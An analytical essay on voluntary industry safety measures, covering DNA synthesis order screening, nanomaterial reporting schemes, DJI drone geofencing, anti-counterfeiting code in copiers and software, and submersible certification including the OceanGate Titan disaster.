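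Many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar with ethicists, social scientists and policy specialists. Topics included mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists had warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make.

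### Voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

Nanotechnology companies make materials with particles or fibres less than about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth the width of a human hair. Materials this small can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and in the early 2000s scientists worried that some might damage the lungs or build up in the environment. Several companies responded with voluntary codes. The chemical company BASF adopted one in 2004, and in 2007 DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a method for assessing a material's risks from manufacture to disposal. A British group that included the Royal Society and a trade association drafted a code for the whole industry.

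Governments also asked companies to report which nanomaterials they were making and what they knew about their safety. Britain's scheme ran from 2006 to 2008 and received only about a dozen submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened a larger one in January 2008. By the time of its interim report a year later, 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials. The agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported. Only four companies had agreed to help develop new safety data, and the agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

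Companies gained little by taking part. Reporting could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and testing could produce evidence for regulators or an injured customer's lawyer. A company that stayed out faced no penalty and could still benefit if the schemes reassured the public. The danger also remained unclear. In 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a household spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found it contained no nanoparticles. Governments eventually made reporting mandatory. France required companies to report nanomaterials from 2013, and the United States adopted its own reporting rule in 2017.

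### Why scientists agreed more readily than companies

| | Fission papers | Recombinant DNA | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience of the risk | Low until war began | High among biologists | Low |
| Size of the field | A few laboratories at first | Small enough for one meeting to represent | Many companies in different industries |
| Gatekeepers | Journal editors | Journals and the NIH | None with control over most producers |
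| Commercial stakes | Mostly distant | Small at first | Products already on sale |

Loke attributes the failure in nanotechnology partly to the low salience of the risk. He suspects that abstract arguments alone will seldom produce an agreement. The fission case supports this, since Szilard's reasoning persuaded few people until Germany was at war. Recombinant DNA is a partial exception. Berg's colleagues stopped their experiments because of scenarios they had worked out on paper, although recent experiments had made those scenarios easier to believe.

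Gatekeepers such as journal editors and funding bodies may have mattered more. An editor sees a paper before the public does, and a funding body can withhold money from a laboratory that breaks the rules. Both could enforce an agreement easily, with powers they already had. Nobody had comparable power over a company that sold nanomaterials without testing them. The physicists' attempt in 1939 failed when journals did not yet have a system for withholding papers, even though the field was tiny and had no products on the market.

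The effect of commercial stakes is harder to separate from that of the other factors, because the nanomaterials industry was also larger and had no strong gatekeeper. Commercial stakes did influence Joliot, who hoped to attract money for nuclear power. Biologists agreed to pause just before their field became a business. Herbert Boyer, who helped invent the recombinant DNA method, co-founded the genetic engineering company Genentech in 1976. But agreement is still possible in a commercial market, since companies that make DNA to order have adopted joint standards for screening their customers.

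## DNA synthesis companies and the screening of orders

Companies that make DNA to order are the most complete example of a young commercial industry adopting safety measures before harm occurred. The leading firms began checking orders in the early 2000s, and by June 2026 there was no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a weapon. But not every firm adopted the checks, and by that date several that had were asking Congress to make them compulsory.

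### What the companies sell and what they check

A DNA molecule carries genetic information in the order, or sequence, of chemical units called nucleotides. A scientist who needs a particular gene can enter its sequence on a supplier's website, pay by credit card and receive the DNA by express mail. *Double-Edged DNA*, an account of the industry's early years in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that scientists use these products to study how cells work and to develop vaccines and medicines. About 200 companies now make DNA as long as a gene, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. A third are in China and a quarter in the United States.

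The fear is that someone could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus and use it to make the virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them told the *New York Times* that the work was meant as a warning. Almost all the harm from an attack with a virus made this way would fall on people who had never dealt with the company that supplied the DNA.

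Screening software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and the company decides whether to fill the order. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered part of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes haemorrhagic fever, from Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company near Seattle. Blue Heron reviewed the order, concluded that it was legitimate and supplied the DNA, presumably for work on a vaccine.

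### From one firm to a joint effort

Blue Heron at first checked only its customers. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, it began checking the sequences they ordered as well, without waiting for its rivals. The letters made it much easier to imagine someone using biology as a weapon, although they had nothing to do with synthetic DNA.

Scientists began discussing a common approach a few years later. After the field's first big conference, in June 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church circulated a proposal for suppliers to screen every order and a clearing house to investigate suspicious ones. He also wanted licences for the machines and chemicals used to make DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

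In December 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the much less dangerous virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA synthesis companies worried that they might unwittingly help a customer break the law, which gave them a reason to take an interest in regulation.

The industry had a near miss in June 2006, when a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA. Scientists had helped the reporter choose a piece that posed as little danger as possible. The story led to calls for tighter regulation, and Epstein and colleagues think it probably showed suppliers that a single misuse would damage them all. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to make their checks more consistent and to lobby for sensible rules, which they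 wanted in place "before anything bad happened".

By October 2007, the consortium had worked with the FBI to develop a way for companies to report suspicious orders. But the firms had not agreed on who would pay for the consortium, which relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the United States require suppliers to screen orders and tie research funding to the use of suppliers that did. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead. They feared that binding rules would hold back research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage, and they expected the technology to change faster than regulations could.

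### Two standards in one month

In April 2007 five German companies formed a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology. At a workshop in Munich a year later, its members agreed not to compete over security and to share the work of building a screening system. Their draft code required a human expert to examine any close match between an order and the sequences in GenBank, the public database kept by the NIH. This review was thorough but expensive, and the falling price of DNA left less money to pay the experts.

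In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare each order with a list of worrying sequences, without needing an expert. Critics objected that it was less capable than the checks many firms already made, and the journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". GeneArt and DNA2.0 had dropped the proposal by September.

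The German association finished its code on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and their own protocol. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the five companies had more than 80 per cent of the world market for synthetic genes.

The two standards were nearly identical in substance, and both required human experts, but they differed in who controlled them. The German group had drafted its code openly and left technical details to a panel of experts. Blue Heron and GeneArt disliked the panel because it would not answer directly to the companies. The IGSC wrote its protocol in secret and gave only its own members a say in future changes, which worried smaller firms.

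The cheapest screening standard could easily have won. It did not, partly because large pharmaceutical companies bought a lot of DNA and were unlikely to take a supplier's word that it screened orders. The German association expected these buyers to want more than a seal of approval on a website, so it planned to certify its members every year and considered testing them with fake orders. The buyers could act as anchor firms. It also helped that five companies could decide on a standard for most of the market, as Olson's theory of small groups would predict.

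### A weaker federal method

The US government published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC's announcement and a final version in October 2010. Under its "Best Match" method, software would flag an order if part of it resembled a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists more closely than it resembled anything else. Loke's review of self-governance found this method weaker than either private standard. Scientists who discussed the draft in Washington in January 2010 had also considered it weaker, because the companies' experts considered a wider range of dangers.

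Although the federal method was weaker in some ways, The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes that the method examined sequences in finer detail than the consortium did and gave companies a clear rule for what counted as a match. The federal guidance also told them which warning signs to look for in a customer.

One participant at the Washington meeting warned that an official endorsement of Best Match could lower standards. Firms that wanted cheap screening would adopt it, and the rest would have to follow to stay competitive. Laufer and colleagues later modelled the same kind of backfiring, but with a different cause.

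The prediction does not seem to have come true among the leading firms. When the IGSC updated its protocol in 2017, it kept human reviewers and did not limit screening to the American lists. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that suppliers widely followed the voluntary guidance. Companies that had already paid for better systems and had customers who valued them may have had little to gain by switching.

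### How much of the market screens

In 2024, when no country legally required screening, the IGSC's members still had a majority of the global market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC, even though China has no national policy on screening. They also report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

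Market share tends to overstate screening coverage, because a handful of large firms can make most of the sales while dozens of small ones sell without adequate checks. Issues in Science and Technology took the stricter view that even one company that does not screen reduces security everywhere.

IFP disagrees, because screening can also deter attackers. If they cannot tell which suppliers screen, any order might lead to a police investigation. The guide compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it.

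Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wrote the guide and worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model the effect of screening. In the model, an attacker may be deterred before ordering, may meet a supplier that screens, may be caught, and may try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent makes almost no difference in the model, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. The guide proposes a target of 80 per cent.

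Police catch many car thieves, so researchers can measure what deters them, but no such record exists for people who order DNA to make weapons, and the model's figures for deterrence are therefore informed guesses. If the shape of the curve is right, though, it makes free-riding worse, because when few suppliers screen, one more adds almost nothing to public safety, and a firm has little reason to start.

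### How well the checks work

In May 2024 the gene-drive researcher Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues published a test of 38 suppliers. They found that 36 were willing to provide DNA that could have helped recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC.

The consortium called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT. It said its members had checked both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is reasonable, since customer screening exists to let legitimate scientists buy sensitive material, and the test cannot show how the companies would have treated an unknown customer. But IFP reports that several unpublished studies, one of which its authors worked on, also found the industry's screening inadequate. The researchers kept those studies private for security reasons, so outsiders cannot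 judge them.

Interviews with 18 companies, also published in 2024, suggest a more mixed picture. According to a summary by Epstein and colleagues, suppliers treated each order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but the methods and sensitivity of the checks varied between companies. The interviewers blamed this variation on the lack of standardised oversight.

In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, showed that AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous sequences that some screening software missed. The team helped develop a software patch, and in a second attempt the improved tools missed only 3 per cent. IFP adds that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function when scientists tested them. The original gap may therefore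 have been less dangerous than it looked. The firms found and patched the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it.

### Why voluntary screening stopped spreading

The cost of screening is modest. Several organisations offer free software for checking sequences, and IFP thinks suppliers can no longer credibly claim that this step is too expensive. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their publications and employers and search sanctions lists. One study put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

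A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210. For a new customer who places a single order, the human check would add between 7 and 20 per cent to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent. The increase from the human check is close to the 10 per cent efficiency gap that Christiano thinks society could probably manage. Repeat orders would spread the cost of either check over more purchases.

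Even a small cost can deter a firm from screening orders if it gets nothing in return. Many customers pay nothing extra for screening. Suppliers think an attack is very unlikely, and IFP points out that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good records. A small supplier's gain from screening (v + pL in the condition for acting alone) is therefore close to zero, while the possible harm to outsiders is enormous. A British analysis estimated that compulsory screening would bring society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

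The large firms had more to lose because they had valuable reputations, pharmaceutical customers and a strong interest in avoiding badly drafted laws. A small supplier shares little of this, and it can free-ride on the industry's good reputation.

Screening can also lose a company business directly. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), Jason Gammack, the chief executive of the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. Suppliers that skip it "may win the order". He gives no figures on how often this happens, but theory predicts this incentive when outsiders can take business from members of an agreement.

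A public label might have helped careful firms win back some of that business, as the German association hoped when it designed its seal of approval. But IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers could read them too. Labels are the usual way to reward careful firms, yet in this industry they could reduce attackers' uncertainty about which suppliers screen, and partial screening is useful because of that uncertainty.

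### Firms that asked for regulation

Gammack proposes a single federal standard with audits and penalties. He describes the current system as "largely an honor system" and argues that one supplier's failure can undo the work of all the others. His company already screens orders, so a binding rule would cost it little and would raise costs for rivals that do not screen. This helps explain why an industry would ask for regulation, though it does not make his argument wrong. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that badly designed rules could protect the large suppliers from competition.

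Firms also need to know what a rule would require. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that a supplier without clear guidance loses legitimate customers if it is too cautious, and regulators may later penalise it if it is too permissive. Such suppliers have a reason to oppose strict enforcement, even if they support screening in principle.

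No government had produced a detailed list of dangerous sequences, despite nearly two decades of requests. Beal and Alexanian propose that the industry start with what it can agree on. An analysis by the IGSC found that experts agreed on the risk of about 76 per cent of the sequences in its test sets and disputed only 5 per cent. Scientists knew too little about the rest to classify them. Regulators could enforce the rule for the clear cases while research continued on the others.

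The proposal has three stages. Suppliers would first prove that they have a working screening system. They would then have to meet higher standards for checking sequences and customers. Later improvements would include advance approval for trusted customers and a system for reporting anomalies, like the one in aviation. At each stage, enforcement would benefit the firms that had already adopted the standard, because it would burden only those that had not. Voluntary adoption would build support for a law instead of replacing it. The weakest part is the customer check, which still depends heavily on personal judgement.

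On 3 June 2026 a much wider group called for a law in an open letter. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) identifies the organisers as two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and the list of signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Gammack, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience and the chair of the IGSC's board. Esvelt and Jason Crawford, who writes on the philosophy of safety, also signed.

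The signatories asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening. They called the evidence on whether AI has already increased the danger "genuinely mixed", but thought AI might well remove some of the knowledge barriers that have stopped would-be attackers.

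The DNA companies' support in the letter is more significant than the AI companies', because the DNA companies would have to obey the law. The AI companies were asking for a rule that would bind another industry and reduce a risk that their own products might increase, at almost no cost to them. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence of how they would respond to a costly rule on their own industry.

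### The American policy of November 2026

The US government had already begun to move away from voluntary guidance. In 2024 the Biden administration required recipients of federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline.

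| Year | Legal force | Shortest sequence covered | Who checks the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Voluntary | 200 nucleotides | No official check |
| 2023 | Voluntary | 50 nucleotides | No official check |
| 2024 | Condition of federal funding | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
| 2026 | Condition of federal funding | 50 nucleotides | A federal agency tests them |

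*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes a US policy on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another organisation, must buy them only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years.

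The same rule covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's laboratory. A certified machine must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will also write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers itself.

The penalties apply mainly to buyers. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also treat a violation as fraud under the False Claims Act. The policy takes effect in stages and comes fully into force in October 2027.

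The American government funds so much research that few suppliers, wherever they are based, can afford to lose its grant holders as customers. The 2024 rule had begun to influence suppliers even before it took effect. IFP reports that at least one German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but the policy does not require this, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. NTI notes that a later administration could change the policy, and that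 NIST's duties depend on available funding.

Three biologists cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some of its wording vague and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic.

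Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers nationwide. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States to screen. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027.

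In California, Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in February 2026 to impose similar requirements within the state, but it had not become law by June. Gammack welcomed the effort but thought separate state laws would be hard to administer. In December 2025 the European Commission went further than Washington by proposing compulsory screening for all companies that sell synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027.

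### Whether screening has prevented an attack

The lack of any known attack with synthetic DNA is weak evidence that screening works, because screening may have deterred attackers or there may have been none. Blue Heron's early experience fits either explanation. In the company's first years of screening, its software flagged many sequences from pathogens, but its experts never found a customer with malicious intent. Nearly all the flagged orders came from scientists working on vaccines or studying disease.

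Other explanations are plausible. Some researchers argue that the main barrier has been the practical skill needed to make a working pathogen, which people cannot get from written instructions. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that sees compulsory screening as largely for show, because research institutions already have their own safety rules. A second group values screening mainly because it protects the industry from lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A third fears a catastrophe and wants universal checks.

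AI may make it easier for unskilled people to make a virus. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 people with no background in biology spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Access to AI models did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but people with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

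If the danger was small in the 2000s, the early adopters spent money on a threat that was not yet serious. Their work was still useful because it showed that large companies could screen orders and stay in business, and it gave officials a method to build on. The November 2026 policy requires suppliers to keep their records for at least eight years, the same period IGSC members chose for themselves in 2009.

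## Safeguards that manufacturers added voluntarily: drones, colour copiers and submersibles

The large DNA suppliers have screened orders for about two decades, but voluntary safeguards do not always last. One drone manufacturer blocked its drones from flying near airports for more than ten years and then stopped. Makers of copiers and image software agreed to help central banks prevent counterfeiting and still do. Most operators of deep-diving submersibles had outside experts certify their vessels, but one operator declined, and five people died aboard its vessel.

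### Blocking flights near airports

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the world's leading maker of small drones, began programming its drones to stay out of the airspace around airports and other sensitive sites, although no law required it. DJI (2025) recalls that consumer drones were still a novelty at the time and that there were few formal rules for flying them.

The method is called geofencing. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that the drone used its built-in GPS receiver to compare its position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot when the drone was close to a zone, and the drone would not fly into a zone or take off inside one.

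The danger became much more visible in 2015. A DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January. In August the Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones had flown close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row. Senator Chuck Schumer then introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, and in October the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones.

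DJI upgraded its system that November to include temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and crowded stadiums. Pilots with a good reason to fly in restricted zones could unlock some of them by registering a phone number and a credit card. A rival, 3D Robotics, introduced its own geofencing the same week. Hexo, a smaller company, supported the idea but had not fully implemented it. Kevin Pomfret, a drone lawyer, told Leswing that the industry had heard the calls for action and might be hoping to hold off "draconian legislation"; Schumer's bill stalled.

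The threat of regulation may explain the upgrade, but it explains the original system less well, because DJI introduced that two years before these events. Geofencing was probably cheap to add, because the drones already carried GPS. DJI also had more to lose than its rivals from a public backlash. Leswing reports that 71 per cent of government approvals for commercial drone use involved DJI hardware. DJI's position resembles Olson's exception, in which one member of a group has enough at stake to pay for a shared good alone.

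### From blocks to warnings

DJI began to remove the blocks in January 2024, starting with Britain and several European Union countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025. Pilots who approach an airport now see a warning they can dismiss. In November 2025 DJI (2025) announced that it would turn all its remaining no-fly zones worldwide into warning zones and close its unlocking service early in 2026.

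In a post defending the American change, DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot, not the manufacturer, responsible for a flight. It said that in more than ten years they had not made geofencing compulsory, and had instead chosen methods such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate so that the authorities can trace it. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* reports that the FAA confirmed it did not require geofencing.

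DJI also had practical complaints. A commercial pilot could get instant permission from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport, but then had to wait for DJI's staff to review a separate request to unlock the drone. These delays affected emergency services as well as businesses. DJI's map also followed an international standard for the airspace around airports, so it did not always match the FAA's map.

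These real costs may explain why the firm's calculation changed. In the condition for acting alone, v is what customers will pay for a safeguard, and v is negative for a business that loses work while it waits for an unlock. But DJI could have dealt with both complaints by adopting the FAA's map and unlocking a drone automatically once the FAA had approved the flight, so only the argument about responsibility supports removing the blocks altogether.

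In 2015 DJI said that its drones would "by default, not fly into or take off in" places that raised safety or security concerns. This makes it hard to accept the company's claim that geofencing had "always been an educational" tool and never a means of enforcement.

Brendan Schulman, who used to work on policy and legal affairs at DJI, was among the critics. NTD's *Chinese Dronemaker DJI Drops Geofencing Function in US* (2025) quotes his complaint that DJI had replaced an automatic barrier with "warnings that the user can choose to ignore". He pointed out that the change came almost exactly ten years after the White House crash, the kind of accident that geofencing prevents. His objection is strongest for careless or ignorant pilots, because a block stops the flight even if the pilot has never heard of the rules, while Remote ID helps the police find the pilot afterwards.

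Other critics suspected retaliation. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the change months earlier. The first European countries lost their blocks a year before the American announcement, which supports DJI's account. Even so, the prospect of a ban may have weakened DJI's reasons to keep the blocks, since a company gains little goodwill from a voluntary safeguard if it expects the government to exclude its products anyway.

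There is little evidence about how removing the blocks affected safety. DJI says the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. Because the company removed the blocks earlier in some countries than in others, researchers could compare incidents between the two groups. Serious collisions are rare, so they would probably have to count near misses instead.

On 8 January 2025, a DJI drone hit and damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The accident was widely reported, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of removing the American blocks, because DJI removed them five days later. According to Moore, the aircraft also seems to have been flying outside the temporary restrictions, so geofencing might not have stopped the drone anyway.

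### How central banks recruited the makers of copiers

The safeguards against copying banknotes began with a request from the central banks that issue them. In the early 1990s, according to Currency News, the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on the threat from colour copiers and scanners. Central banks then made a series of agreements with manufacturers of copying equipment. If someone tries to copy a protected note on a machine with the safeguard, the machine stops and alerts the user.

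Home computers and cheap scanners then let many more people make passable copies. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) records that in May 2000 the G10 governors authorised work on a system for personal computers. During development, the central banks sought acceptance from hardware and software companies. By March 2004 the system was ready, and several leading manufacturers had adopted it voluntarily.

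People were already using computers to counterfeit money, so this was not strictly action before harm. The central banks were trying to stop a small problem from growing as the equipment became cheaper and better.

The central banks bore much of the cost. They developed the system and offered the code to manufacturers for free, as a Federal Reserve spokeswoman explained in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). They also have a long-term contract with Digimarc, which supplies the underlying technology. Digimarc (2022) announced that it and the banks had renewed the contract two years early, extending it to the end of 2029. Manufacturers presumably paid their own engineers to install and test the code.

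Central banks also tried to avoid putting customers off. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its staff work with manufacturers so that products show no noticeable loss of performance, and that the system does not track users. People with a legitimate reason to reproduce a banknote can get images from the central bank. The efficiency gap is therefore close to zero for nearly all customers. DJI's blocks, by contrast, interfered with the daily work of some of its best customers.

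The number of participating companies is not public, and the Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to give it, citing confidentiality agreements. Adobe added the safeguard to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003, but the press did not report it until the following January. An Adobe spokesman said that other software companies had done the same earlier. Given this secrecy, few customers could have chosen a product for its safeguard, so manufacturers are very unlikely to have adopted it to attract buyers.

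Officially, the manufacturers acted out of concern about the harm that counterfeit money does to their customers and the public. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with governments or avoid a law, but the central banks' statements give no evidence of this. Because the code was free and did not reduce performance, even a weak motive could have been enough for manufacturers to adopt it.

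It is also hard to measure how much the copying safeguard has contributed to keeping counterfeiting low. The central banks' group says that overall counterfeiting remains low, but it describes the safeguard as only one of several layers of protection. Banknotes have other security features that help people recognise a fake, and the police pursue counterfeiters. The arrangement has lasted, though, and the group has grown from 27 member institutions in 2004 to 36 now.

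### How submersible certification worked

A submersible is a small underwater vessel that needs a support ship to carry or tow it to the dive site. Its owner can apply to have it "classed" by a classification society, an independent body that sets technical standards for ships and checks whether vessels meet them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), on the loss of the submersible *Titan*, describes how the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) does this. ABS engineers review the design, certify the materials, and check the vessel during construction and testing. They then inspect it throughout its working life, and it must keep passing these inspections to stay in class.

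Some governments, including those of the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan, require submersibles to be classed. International guidelines bind only operators in countries that have written them into law. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concludes that safety therefore depends largely on what owners and operators choose to do.

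American law was formally stricter, requiring a Coast Guard inspection certificate for any submersible with even one paying passenger. But the Coast Guard had no design standards of its own for submersibles, and it would not certify one to carry passengers below 150 feet (46 metres), roughly the greatest depth that rescue divers can reach. An American company that wanted to take tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*, at about 3,800 metres, therefore had no ordinary way to obtain a certificate, however safe its vessel was. Industry leaders told the investigators that the depth limit discouraged legitimate operators and may have encouraged others to ignore the rules.

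Voluntary classing nevertheless seems to have worked well for decades. ABS had classed about 100 submersibles by 2023. The U.S. Coast Guard says the industry's established practices have contributed to a strong safety record, and notes that the last deep-sea rescue of a crew was in 1973. A member of the industry told Dockwalk that classed submersibles had gone "50 years without an incident", although he was trying to reassure nervous customers at the time. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from this record without a count of dives. Careful operators may also have been more likely to seek certification, so classing may not fully explain the record.

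### How one operator declined certification

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, began in 2009 by buying a steel submersible that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had already classed, but which could dive to only about 300 metres. OceanGate wanted to take five people at a time much deeper. It could not find a manufacturer that would build a suitable vessel at a price it could afford, so it built the *Titan*, with a carbon-fibre hull between titanium ends.

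ABS's rules did not allow carbon fibre for the pressure hull of a submersible. An inventor could still apply to use a new material through the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, but the tests were demanding. They included putting three full-size hulls under six times their maximum working pressure and loading a hull repeatedly to its working pressure. The number of dives allowed would be half the number of cycles tested, minus 1,000. Approval for 100 dives would therefore require 2,200 cycles, witnessed by an independent body.

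The US accident report, NTSB (2025), cites a customs declaration that valued the *Titan* and its launch system together at about $4.2 million. Building and testing several extra hulls would have been a very large expense for a company of that size. OceanGate never applied to ABS. Its first deep-sea hull cracked in 2019, and its second made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before the company used it for passenger dives to the *Titanic*.

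In February 2019 OceanGate published a blog post called "Why Isn't TITAN Classed?". It argued that approving a new design could take years, that explaining each innovation to outsiders was "anathema" to rapid progress, and that most accidents result from human error, which classing does little to prevent. Classing does focus on the vessel and not on how people operate it, but this is a reason to have good operating procedures as well as certification, and the *Titan*'s eventual failure was in its hull.

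Other people in the industry tried to intervene. In March 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The society's board decided that its by-laws did not allow it to send the letter, but a draft reached OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. When Rush telephoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to say that he was leaving the association, the chairman replied, "You never paid to be part of the association." The society therefore could not put pressure on Rush by threatening to expel him.

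Government had more power but did not use it in time. OceanGate asked about registering the *Titan* in the Bahamas, learned in 2019 that the authorities there would expect a classed vessel, and did not pursue the application. It then operated the *Titan* without registering it anywhere, and called its paying passengers "mission specialists" to avoid the American rules on passengers. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard confronted him. In 2018 OceanGate fired its operations director soon after he objected to the state of the first hull. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate promptly. The U.S. Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity to intervene.

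On 18 June 2023 the *Titan* imploded on its way down to the *Titanic*. Rush was piloting it, and he died with the four other people on board, three of them passengers.

Nearly all the danger fell on OceanGate's customers and on Rush, so the company had a much stronger reason to prevent the accident than a factory has to prevent pollution. It failed mainly because Rush badly underestimated the risk. He relied on sensors that were supposed to detect damage in time for the *Titan* to surface. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang near the end of a dive, and the sensor readings changed afterwards. Nobody at OceanGate analysed the data properly, and the dives continued. Outside inspection is most useful when a firm is wrongly confident that its product is safe, as OceanGate was.

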